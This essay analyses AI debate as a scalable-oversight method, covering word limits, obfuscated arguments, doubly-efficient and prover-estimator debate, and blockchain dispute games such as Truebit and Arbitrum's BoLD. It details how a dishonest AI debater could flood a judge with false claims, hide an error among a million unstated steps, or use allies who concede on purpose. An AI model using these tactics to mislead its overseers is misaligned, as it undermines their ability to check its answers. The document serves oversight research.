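An undecided judge may also find the false claim as convincing as a true one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade people of true and false answers. True and false answers were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own answer, but false ones did relatively worse when people were already confident of the truth. Debate judges may often lack that confidence. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

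Suppose Alice and Bob may each use 150 words. Alice fills hers with ten false claims, and Bob needs 75 words to refute each one, so he can answer two and must leave eight unanswered. Doubling the limit for both doesn't help him, because Alice can then make 20 claims and Bob can answer four, which leaves 16.

A designer could give Bob more space, or let the judge choose which claims he should expand on. The table compares these rules when Alice makes ten claims, assuming that Bob knows which are false and the judge, who doesn't, picks at random:

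| Rule | Most words the judge reads | Chance that Bob exposes the false claim if there is only one | Claims left unanswered if all ten are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both debaters get 150 words | 300 | 100% | 8 |
| Bob gets 750 words to reply | 900 | 100% | 0 |
| The judge picks two claims for Bob to answer in 75 words each | 300 | 20% | 8 |

Equal limits work well here if the judge treats one exposed falsehood as a reason to distrust everything else Alice said. Bob then needs to refute only one claim, and he can choose the one that takes the fewest words to refute. If the judge instead treats unanswered claims as conceded, as in policy debate, Alice keeps eight points she doesn't deserve. So how the judge treats unanswered claims can matter more than how long the debaters may speak.

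The original debate proposal had judges rule against anyone caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues relaxed that rule because honest debaters also make mistakes. If an honest debater makes ten claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. Ruling against the debater for any false claim would be harsh, but a judge could still give less weight to a debater's other claims after a serious false one.

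Giving Bob extra space lets him answer everything, but it triples the judge's reading. It also suits only debates where one side makes claims and the other responds. In most of these experiments both sides do both, and the judge doesn't know in advance which debater is honest. A dishonest debater could ask for the same extra space and fill it with new claims. The designer could reserve the space for replies, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as a reply.

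A real judge would probably choose claims better than chance, but the experiments give little reason to expect a large gain from letting judges direct the debate. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters between rounds, and AI judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions. It seems better to let the opponent, who knows more, choose what to challenge. The judge can then ask for a longer explanation if the short one isn't clear.

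Some refutations won't fit into a single speech, however well the opponent chooses what to include. The opponent could continue in the next round, if there is one. In a three-round debate where both sides write at the same time, neither can answer what the other says in the third round, so a false claim is safest there. Michael and colleagues recommend that debaters always argue as if another round might follow. A designer who needs a fixed ending could forbid new claims in the final speech.

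Verifying quotations may also make refutations shorter. Khan and colleagues used a program to check whether each quotation appeared in the story, and told judges to trust only the verified ones. They also told debaters to point out when an opponent had no quotations. Bob can then answer an unsupported claim in one sentence, instead of proving that nothing in the story supports it. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, and were more accurate when they saw only the quotations than when they saw the full debate.

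Genuine quotations can mislead out of context, and an honest debater may need a longer passage to show this. But lack of space doesn't seem to have been the main problem in these experiments. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% and had not responded adequately to the other side in 26%. The word limit may have contributed to some of those weak responses. The limit would probably do more harm in a debate about a calculation or a scientific theory, where no single quotation can show that the other side is wrong.

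## How a short debate can still hide an error

A word limit controls how much the judge reads, but a short claim can depend on a much longer argument. "There is no prime factor below X" is seven words, yet nobody may be able to check it if it refers to a 617-digit number. Irving and colleagues limited the number of statements in a debate from the start, but debaters still produced obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither the opponent nor the judge can locate.

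### A million steps behind a short transcript

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into two smaller claims that together imply it. Bob picks one of the two to dispute, Alice splits that one in the same way, and they continue for 20 rounds until they reach a claim that the judge can check directly. Each round doubles the number of claims on which the debate could end, so the debate has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible endpoints.

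The judge sees only the path Bob chose. If each claim takes 15 words, the 20 pairs of claims come to 600 words, which a person can read in two and a half minutes. That is well within the 900 words Khan and colleagues allowed in their debates. Reading all the endpoints would take more than 1,000 hours.

If exactly one endpoint is false, only one path leads to it. Bob has to pick the half with the error 20 times in a row, because after one wrong turn he is disputing claims that are all true. His chance of success depends heavily on how well he can tell the halves apart:

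| Chance that Bob picks the right half in each round | Chance that he reaches the error |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.0001% |
| 75% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

Alice doesn't need to know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic that always produces exactly one false endpoint. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement, F. She picks another statement, A, that seems equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

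- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these claims imply F. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is false. So exactly one claim is false, even if nobody knows which.

Alice can then split either claim the same way. To defend A, she picks a new uncertain statement, B, and makes two claims. The first is that B implies A. The second is that if the first claim is true, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these two claims is false.

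She needs only one new statement per round, or 20 for the whole debate. She never states the other million or so steps, though she could have been asked to defend any of them. A tighter limit on her words or claims therefore hardly restricts her.

### The chance of finding one wrong step

Suppose an argument has *n* steps, one of them is wrong, and Bob may challenge *k* of them. If he has no idea where the error is, he can only challenge steps at random:

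**chance of finding the error = *k* ÷ *n***

The first row below is the earlier example of 1,000 steps and 30 checks. The other rows show what various limits would do:

| Limit | Steps in Alice's argument | Bob's challenges | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further limit | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Half as many steps for Alice | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| A tenth as many steps for Alice | 100 | 30 | 30% |
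| Half as much for both | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| A tenth as much for both | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| No more steps than Bob can challenge | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| A short transcript of the 20-round argument | 1,048,576 | 30 | 0.003% |

Limiting Alice alone helps in proportion to how strict the limit is, but limiting both sides equally doesn't help, because it reduces the number of challenges along with the number of steps.

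In the last row, each challenge is a separate 20-round debate that reaches a different endpoint. Each debate is short, but the argument still has more than a million places where an error could be. To improve Bob's chances, a limit has to apply to the whole argument, including the parts the judge never sees.

A better search method would not help much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of human judgements that any such search needs. The bound applies when people can only give verdicts on individual questions and the debaters know nothing about how people reach those verdicts. Even if Bob and the judge can see all 1,048,576 endpoints, they need verdicts on at least 839,000 of them, about 80%, to be right at least 90% of the time both when the argument is sound and when it is flawed.

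Bob does much better when a few mistakes aren't enough to make the conclusion false. If it can be false only when at least a quarter of the steps are wrong, then whenever it is false, Bob finds an error at least 58% of the time with three random challenges and at least 94% of the time with ten, however long the argument is. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong.

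### What a strict limit leaves out

A designer could allow only arguments short enough for the judge to check in full. If the judge has time for 30 checks, the limit is 30 steps. No error can stay hidden in an argument this short, but the limit also excludes every true answer that takes more than 30 steps to support.

Suppose that of 100 true answers, 40 need at most 30 steps to argue, another 30 need up to 300, and the rest need more. With a limit of 30 steps, honest debaters can establish only 40. With a limit of 300, they can present arguments for 70, but the judge misses the error 90% of the time when a false argument has one bad step in 300.

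Expert knowledge may be especially hard to fit within such a limit. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they could not explain step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may see at once which approach will work. To convince a judge without that experience, the physicist has to replace the intuition with a long chain of simpler claims.

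A reader commenting on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that both debaters first write out their full arguments in language the judge understands, then quote from each other's. The reply was that this would work, and that debate might run much like this in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust enough for a judge to verify.

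### Doubly-efficient debate

A debater can often write far more than a judge can read. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a method that uses this difference. Alice writes down the result of every step in an agreed procedure, Bob points to a step she got wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This is an earlier form of the cross-examination that Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used to calculate how little a judge needs to read.

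The procedure can be a computer program or instructions in ordinary language. If the disputed step calls for human judgement, a person provides it. The 2023 version also limits how much work an honest debater has to do.

Bob can find the error because the procedure is fixed in advance and he can carry out every step himself. In the 20-round debate, Alice invents the steps as she goes and can choose ones that Bob cannot check. The 2023 paper also has a halving version, in which Alice reports the state of the calculation at its midpoint and Bob picks the half with the mistake, which he can identify by running each half and comparing the result with hers.

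The method is doubly efficient because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. For a procedure with *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, while the number of human judgements stays the same however large *T* is. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also provide a version for uncertain judgements. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and she must leave out studies with clear flaws. When she leaves one out, she also predicts how many people would agree that it is flawed, say three-quarters. If Bob thinks her prediction is wrong, he stops the debate, and human raters assess the study. Alice wins if the share of raters who find it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

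This version has a weaker guarantee. The judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate can widen this gap, and the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

This version also assumes that the final answer isn't too sensitive to individual judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, *K*. If the chance that people say yes to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance that the whole procedure ends in yes must shift by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of *K*. In a long procedure where every judgement matters, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and the method then saves no human effort.

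The exact figures in the proof require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even when *K* is 1, which is far from practical. About 400 raters are usually enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points, so a real system could use far fewer ratings, but it would lose the proven guarantee.

The method depends most of all on Alice being able to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. A machine could produce the million endpoints of the 20-round argument, but a 40-round argument would have about a trillion. Li and colleagues observe that doubly-efficient debate can reduce the human judgements in such a branching argument to one, but they consider it infeasible in most cases for the debaters to work through every branch, which they would still have to do.

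The debaters must also be able to predict human judgement very accurately. If Bob misjudges what raters will say, he may challenge a correct step and lose. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of question, the debate will confirm their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the method could work when human judges get some questions wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments that are too long to write out. In their method, Bob no longer has to find Alice's error. He estimates how likely her claims are to be true, and she has to find an error in his estimates:

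1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely he thinks a yes is. The rules draw an answer at random using Bob's estimate, and Alice earns a small payment if it matches hers.
2. Alice predicts whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is.
4. The rules compare what these new estimates imply about the claim with Bob's earlier estimate. If the figure has moved in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains the difference on average. If it has moved the other way, she loses it.
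5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the rules compare that verdict with Bob's estimate in the same way.

Any points Alice gains come from Bob. Suppose Bob thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true. Alice says this is too high and splits the claim into two sub-claims that must both hold. If Bob treats them as independent and gives each a 60% chance, he implies that the claim has only a 36% chance, so he loses 44 points to Alice. He can avoid this loss by choosing estimates consistent with his mistaken 80%, but he then carries the mistake into later rounds, until the human verdict exposes it. The number of points at stake grows each round, so Alice gains more when she exposes Bob than she lost to him earlier.

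Now suppose Alice supports a false claim with four sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, the sub-claim is true three-quarters of the time and she gains 25 points. The rest of the time she loses 75, so her average gain is zero. Bob doesn't have to find the false sub-claim, because Alice can't find it either and so can't gain from it.

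Alice is guaranteed a minimum average payment if she is honest, can answer every sub-claim, and makes an argument that is stable in a sense explained below. If she gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that holds her average close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she gets right. He needs somewhat more computing power than she has, but he doesn't have to solve the sub-claims she couldn't solve. Training that finds the best strategies for both debaters should therefore lead Alice to answer nearly all questions correctly.

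### Arguments that can survive mistakes

An argument is stable if small doubts about its sub-claims create only limited doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ (rho). If each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from those answers has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. This must hold even if the mistakes tend to occur together.

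Suppose Alice argues that most studies of a drug find that it works, and 66 of 99 support her. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 3.9% chance of being wrong, so ρ is about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies support her, a single wrong study would overturn the majority, and ρ is 50. In a chain of 99 steps that must all be right, ρ is 99.

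The method therefore handles evidence that accumulates better than reasoning in which every step is essential. If Alice can support a true answer only with an unstable argument, she loses on average. This is deliberate, because the method can't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one. It excludes arguments for being unstable rather than for being long, so it still rejects some true answers. It might have excluded Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments, since a mistake at any of many points could have undermined the conclusion.

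Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements being exactly right. That is reasonable for a review of drug studies, but less so for a mathematical proof, where every step can be certain. They suggest that debaters could write mathematical claims as proofs for software to check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. A programmer could make a claim about code more stable by supplying many tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one.

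A more practical difficulty is how much computing Bob needs. The proof's upper limit includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims, about 134 million for nine, and a 90-digit number for the 99 drug studies. Many independent pieces of evidence can make an argument more stable, but they also make the limit too large for the theorem to be useful. A trained model might need much less computing than this, but nobody has proved it.

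The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to find him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates towards the truth, which nobody running a real debate would know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her strategy. They leave experiments with language models to future work. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing capable AI systems should concentrate on what those systems can learn, which this proof does not address.

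The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. If training left Alice right on 95% of questions, the remaining 5% could include the ones that matter most. An early version of the theory defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and later joined as authors.

### Checking robust arguments at random

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen later proposed a simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Bob calculates ρ, and Alice loses immediately if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random for the next round, and a human judges the final claim.

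Bob can look for a mistake without knowing which sub-claims are false. He gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of mistakes large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He also makes the total weight of all the sub-claims as small as possible, and this minimum is ρ. If he then picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

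In the drug example, each of the 66 supporting studies gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If most of the research does not really support the drug, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a study picked at random will be wrong at least about 26% of the time. If Alice instead claims exactly 50 supporting studies, that chance could be as low as 2%, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

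Bob's chance of catching a false claim shrinks with every round. With *d* rounds, he catches one at least once in every ρᵈ debates on average. If ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, that is one debate in 1,024, and it would take about 3,070 debates to catch a false claim 95% of the time. This is still far less work than checking the full argument, which would have about 9.5 billion endpoints if each split has 99 sub-claims.

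Li and colleagues also improve on prover-estimator debate by giving a guarantee that holds for each question, not only on average, and by making honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They prove that no method can need substantially fewer human judgements if it can only ask people for verdicts. Reducing the number substantially would require assuming something more about how people judge.

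These guarantees assume that human verdicts are always correct, which matters because each debate has only a small chance of catching a lie. Suppose the judge is wrong 1% of the time. Over 3,070 debates, an honest Alice would lose about 31 to these mistakes. If she lied, she might lose only about three more, so the judge could not reliably tell from her losses whether she had lied.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) develops methods that remove Bob, so that a single AI system proves its answer to a judge. According to Li and colleagues, these methods work if the answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong, or if those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Everyone must also agree on the whole calculation at the start.

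*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports a small test of a related method on 50 images of handwritten digits. The calculations took majority votes over random partial views of each image, and the researchers chose images with robust results. They acknowledge that the judge could have estimated these majorities by sampling about as many views without an AI system. The test therefore shows that the method can run, but not that it helps with a question the judge couldn't answer alone.

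### Setting a limit on the whole argument

Limits help most against flooding, where Bob knows which claims are false and a shorter list leaves him room to answer them all. Against obfuscation, the limit has to cover every step that the conclusion needs. A designer could require Alice to break each claim down until the judge can check it, and give no credit for claims she hasn't finished breaking down when she reaches the limit. The claim that a 617-digit number has no prime factor below X would then get no credit, because Alice couldn't break it into checkable steps within any reasonable limit.

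The right limit also depends on the judge's tools. A computer can quickly and reliably test whether a 617-digit number is composite, which a person could not do by hand. Software can also check every step of a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read. If the judge can rely on such tools, the designer can allow much longer arguments without making errors more likely to go unnoticed.

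## Charging AI debaters for their arguments

Under a limit, debaters can make arguments up to the limit without charge. A charge for each argument gives them a reason to leave out weak ones, but still lets a debater with many good arguments make them all. Whether this works on an AI system depends on what the system, or the people who run it, can lose.

### What a cost means to an AI system

The most direct way to charge a debater for its arguments is to lower its reward in training. A debater trained by reinforcement learning gets a score after each debate, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more common. If a win is worth one point and each argument deducts 0.02, an argument raises the debater's expected score only if it raises the chance of winning by more than two percentage points. Training should gradually remove arguments that help less than that. Deducting points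 has no further effect once training ends.

A limit on computation also applies after training. Suppose each debater may generate 10,000 words of private reasoning per debate. A debater who works on a weak argument then has fewer words left for finding a better one. But inventing a false claim may take less work than refuting it. If Alice needs 100 words to invent one and Bob needs 1,000 to work out what is wrong with it, ten false claims can use up Bob's whole allowance but only 1,000 of Alice's words.

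Money affects an AI debater only through the people who run it. A company that must put up $1,000 for each claim has a reason to retrain a careless debater or stop using it. This incentive requires two operators who gain from beating each other, because if one developer runs both debaters, the money only moves between its own accounts.

A flat charge per word also penalizes honest replies. Suppose a win is worth one point, debaters lose 0.001 points per word, and a false 15-word claim raises Alice's chance of winning by three percentage points unless Bob answers it. Alice loses 0.015 points for making the claim but gains 0.03 on average. If Bob needs 75 words to refute it, he would lose 0.075 points to recover 0.03, so he stays silent and Alice keeps a net gain of 0.015. Deterring her would take a charge above 0.002 points per word, and Bob would then lose more than 0.15 points by replying.

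Charging per argument avoids that imbalance, but it leads Bob to drop a true objection that adds only one percentage point to his chances, along with weak claims. Both debaters also save points if neither says much, which doesn't help the judge. The designer could remove this shared incentive to say little by transferring each charge to the opponent, but Alice would then get her points back whenever Bob had to reply.

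### Penalties for claims shown to be false

A penalty that applies only to false claims spares honest debaters most of the cost, as a refundable bond does for honest authors. A false claim stops being worthwhile when:

**penalty > gain from the claim × (1 − chance of exposure) ÷ chance of exposure**

| Chance that somebody exposes the error | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
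| 50% | 1 |
| 3% (30 checks of a 1,000-step argument) | 32 |
| 0.003% (30 challenges to the 20-round argument) | About 35,000 |

The judge's mistakes limit how high the penalty can go. If the judge wrongly declares 1% of sound claims false, an honest debater benefits on average from making a sound claim only if the penalty is below 99 times the gain. A penalty of 32 times the gain would still leave honest debaters better off for making sound claims, though it would take away about a third of what they earn from them. A penalty of 35,000 times the gain would silence honest debaters too.

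Rare exposure also makes training slow. At 0.003%, a debater would make the 20-round argument about 35,000 times, on average, before it received a penalty. Until then, training would reward the argument whenever it won.

Penalties for falsehood don't cover harm done with true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can behave honestly, within the rules of its task, and still disclose undesirable information through the transcript.

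### Credit only for claims that pass a check

A designer could instead put the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim, so that the judge gives unchecked claims no weight. This removes the reward for flooding the judge with claims. If a debater makes 100 claims and the judge can check 30, the other 70 do nothing for the debater's case.

But false claims that pass the check still earn credit. If 15 of the 30 checked claims are false, an average of 1.5 get through when the judge's check exposes 90% of false claims, and 13.5 get through when it exposes only 10%.

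The designer has to decide how many steps of a long argument the judge must test before the argument counts as checked. If testing 30 of 1,000 steps is enough, an argument with one bad step will usually earn credit. If the judge must test every step, long arguments earn no credit even when they are true.

Prover-estimator debate is also strict, because it rejects unstable arguments even when they support correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety, because an honest estimator can still beat any incorrect argument.

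The judge also needs a default answer for debates in which neither side proves its case, and the side that default favours has less to prove.

### Machines that argue before a weak judge

Computer programs already argue over money before a judge with much less computing power than they have. One such judge is Ethereum, a large blockchain (a public record that many computers maintain together) that can also run programs. Every participating computer repeats every calculation, so the network can handle only small ones. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) compares its processing power to a smartphone's.

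Their proposed system, Truebit, has other computers do the large calculations and post the results. If somebody disputes a result, they play a game before Ethereum:

1. The solver, who posted the result, publishes a short fingerprint of the calculation's state at several evenly spaced points. In practice, nobody can find a different state with the same fingerprint.
2. The challenger names the first point where her own calculation differs.
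3. They repeat this within the disputed stretch until only one step of the calculation remains.
4. Ethereum carries out that step and rules for one side.

A dispute over a calculation with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds if the solver publishes two points per round, or three rounds if it publishes 1,000. Anyone who fails to respond in time loses. As in doubly-efficient debate, the honest side can find the error by running the whole calculation itself.

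In these games, the objector has to act first. If nobody challenges a result within a set period, it is accepted, even though Ethereum has never checked it. The claimant has to defend a result only after someone challenges it.

The alternative is to attach a mathematical proof to every result. Victor Shoup, a cryptographer who helped design the dispute game for Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, estimates in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that this could cost Arbitrum about $14 million a year. A system that required proof only after a challenge might cost about $16 a year in lost interest on a small bond, as long as nobody challenged anything. But its users would have to wait a week for each result to become final.

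### Time allowances and allies who lose on purpose

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes Arbitrum's original dispute game, which gave each side a chess clock. A side's clock ran only while that side had to move, and a side lost if its clock reached zero. Each clock had to hold about a week, because the designers assumed that an attacker might keep honest messages from reaching Ethereum for that long in total. One dispute could therefore take two weeks.

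An attacker with false identities could cause a much longer delay, because each party could take part in only one dispute at a time. One false identity would post a wrong result, and the others would pretend to defend the right one. The attacker would arrange for the liar to face these false defenders first, and each would use up its time and then lose on purpose. Ten identities could cause a delay of about 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only a small group of known parties take part.

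*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) prevents this by making each party publish, in advance, one fingerprint that fixes the state of the whole calculation after every step. A false ally who posts the correct fingerprint can't misrepresent any step later, because the judge checks every move against it. Honest parties can then defend the same claim without trusting each other. BoLD, Arbitrum's replacement for its original game, uses the same idea.

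Identical claims count as one in these games, so an attacker gains nothing by copying a claim. This rule would be hard to apply in a debate with several AI systems on each side. A judge might not recognise that two differently worded arguments are the same, and an AI system assigned to the honest side could still concede an important point on purpose. The debaters could commit to full written arguments at the start, but only if the arguments are short enough to write out.

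### How the cost grows with false identities

An attacker can still post many different false claims. In BoLD, the honest side fights them all at once. Nehab and Teixeira instead hold a knockout tournament, in which the honest side faces one opponent per round and each round eliminates about half of the claims. The table uses Alvarez and colleagues' formulas for the simplest version of each design, with a one-week clock:

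| Different false claims | Disputes for the honest side, BoLD | Disputes for the honest side, tournament | Longest delay, BoLD | Longest delay, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 weeks | 21 weeks |

Nehab and Teixeira tested their tournament with one honest machine and 300 dishonest ones. The disputed calculation worked out the electricity bills of 100 households and took about ten billion instructions. The honest machine won in 128 minutes, with all the machines running on one 48-core computer. The test shows that the honest side can handle the computing, but it did not involve week-long clocks.

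BoLD has run on Ethereum since 12 February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). An unchallenged result becomes final after 6.4 days, according to Arbitrum's technical guide *BoLD*. Arbitrum rounds this to a week elsewhere in its documentation and gives a worst-case delay of 14 days.

To post a result on Arbitrum, someone must put up a bond of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $9.2 million at the price the documentation uses. A challenge requires another 555 ether and then 79 ether as the dispute moves to finer levels of detail. Arbitrum chose these amounts so that an attacker must spend $6.46 for every dollar that defenders spend. Making attackers spend 1,000 times as much as defenders would require a bond of a million ether.

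The bonds are large partly because a dispute delays everyone who wants to withdraw money. In October 2024, when Arbitrum held about $3.4 billion, a week's delay would have cost users about $3.27 million in lost returns, assuming a 5% annual return.

Honest participants lose money too, because ether locked up in a bond earns nothing (Arbitrum Foundation, *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD*). At a return of 3% to 4% a year, locking up 3,600 ether for a year means forgoing 108 to 144 ether. Arbitrum proposes a service fee to make up for this loss, and lets people pool their money to post a bond.

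### Choosing the size of the bond

Shoup analyses the simplest version of BoLD with a formula that shows why a bond can be too small or too large:

**most the honest side needs = (attacker's budget ÷ bond) × cost of refuting one claim + bond**

Suppose the attacker is willing to lose three million ether and each refutation costs 1.3 ether:

| Bond | False claims the attacker can afford | Ether the honest side needs |
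|---|---|---|
| 3 ether | 1,000,000 | 1,300,003 |
| 100 ether | 30,000 | 39,100 |
| 2,000 ether | 1,500 | 3,950 |
| 20,000 ether | 150 | 20,195 |

A small bond lets the attacker flood the honest side with claims, and a large one is itself the main expense. With the best bond, the honest side's cost grows with the square root of the attacker's budget, so an attacker with 100 times as much money makes defence ten times as expensive.

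For cases where the designer doesn't know the attacker's budget, Shoup describes a bond that starts low and rises with each claim, so that the hundredth costs 100 times as much as the first. If the first bond is 1.3 ether, 100 false claims cost the attacker 6,565 ether. An honest party who posts last needs about 131 ether for the bond and 130 to refute the false claims. The attacker can't lower the price by using false identities, because it depends on the total number of claims from all parties. False identities could get around a fee that rises with the number of papers each author submits.

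Tournaments can use much smaller bonds. In *Dave*, Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) present an improved tournament with a bond of three ether. They calculate that a million false claims would cost the attacker three million ether, while the honest side would need ten ether and about five weeks. They estimate that defeating the same attack on the multi-level version of BoLD would take a week but require about 465,000 ether. Their design competes with BoLD, but this estimate agrees with Arbitrum's own ratio of 6.46.

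Shoup objects that a three-ether bond makes delay too cheap. A single false claim in *Dave* can delay a result by 1.75 days. He estimates that this delay would cost users about 200 ether if everyone were trying to withdraw at once. When a reader asked about ordinary conditions, he estimated 1.4 ether, which is less than the bond. The right bond therefore depends on how much harm a delay would do, which can vary greatly from day to day.

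*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes how to keep the honest party's bonds constant by having it face challengers in batches, so that the money it wins from one batch pays for the next. If the first batch has one challenger and each later batch is twice as large as the one before, ten rounds deal with 1,023 challengers. This method can't replenish a human judge's attention, because catching one false claim doesn't give the judge more hours to check the next.

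### The exact final check

In all these blockchain games, everyone agrees on the starting point and the rule for every step, so each step has only one right result. Ethereum can verify the disputed step, either by running it or by checking a mathematical proof of it. An honest party therefore wins every dispute it can afford to finish.

That certainty makes very large bonds tolerable. If the judge got 1% of disputes wrong and the losing side forfeited 3,600 ether, an honest party would expect to lose 36 ether per dispute.

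It also makes false identities much less useful. With a fallible judge, every extra opponent gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an honest claim is out after one wrong verdict, and the mistakes are independent:

| Judge's error rate | Chance of surviving 20 tournament matches | Chance of surviving 300 simultaneous disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 82% | 5% |
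| 10% | 12% | Almost zero |

A tournament could allow each claim several losses before eliminating it. *Dave* does this to protect honest parties whose messages an attacker has blocked. The same rule would protect an honest debater's claim against occasional mistakes by the judge, but the judge would have to hear more debates. It wouldn't help if the judge were consistently wrong about the question.

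Disputes that can't be checked exactly need another way to reach a verdict. *Accord* (2026), a design for another blockchain, gives the example of a client and a freelance developer who disagree about whether the developer delivered $2,000 worth of work. Jurors put up money and vote, and those who agree with the final ruling earn a fee and a share of what the others lose. This works only if honest jurors hold most of the money put up. An attacker can buy a majority or bribe the jurors, so *Accord* tells users to bring only disputes worth less than the cheapest attack would cost.

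Even an exact check may not identify everyone who argued honestly. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* explains that after BoLD confirms the right result, the program on Ethereum still can't determine on its own which challenge bonds supported honest claims, so refunding those bonds requires additional methods. A debate judge who wanted to penalise individual claims would have a similar problem, because the winning side may also have made false claims.

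An AI debate about whether a program produces a certain output could use these games almost unchanged. A debate about whether a policy is wise has no agreed list of steps, and its last step might be a matter of judgement.

### Making somebody check

Dispute games work only if somebody looks for errors. When everyone checks, nobody gains by lying and checking seems a waste of effort, but liars can gain if everyone therefore stops checking. Arbitrum's documentation cites research which found that without a reward for checking, there is no stable outcome in which everyone follows a fixed strategy, and people instead check some of the time. The documentation suggests that future versions could include "attention challenges" that reward honest checkers.

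Teutsch and Reitwießner considered paying people to check, but a payment gives them no reason to check carefully. A reward for finding errors is also a weak incentive if people expect to find none. Their system, Truebit, would therefore plant errors in about one task in 1,000 and pay a jackpot to anyone who found one. If checking a task costs $1, the jackpot must be at least $1,000 to make checking worthwhile. They estimated that the system would add 500% to 5,000% to the cost of each task.

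The jackpot also gives people a reason to take both sides of a dispute. In one example, a solver's bond is ten ether and the average jackpot payout per task is 1,000. Someone could post a wrong answer under one name and report it under another, for an average profit of 990 ether. Truebit therefore requires bonds larger than the expected jackpot plus the cost of a dispute. Nehab and Teixeira describe another scheme that gives the winner half of the loser's bond and destroys the rest, so anyone who takes both sides loses money.

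*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) comes closest to reciprocal reviewing. Several chosen solvers must each submit a result and evidence that they did the calculation independently, so a solver can't stay silent and hope that somebody else has checked. This makes checking more dependable, but the system has to pay for the same calculation several times.

### A duty to answer the other side

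A debate could require each side to accept or dispute every claim the other makes. Debaters already have a reason to find each other's mistakes, but under this rule the judge would no longer have to guess whether Bob ignored a claim because he agreed with it or because he ran out of space. Bob could answer ten claims in ten words and explain only his most important disagreements.

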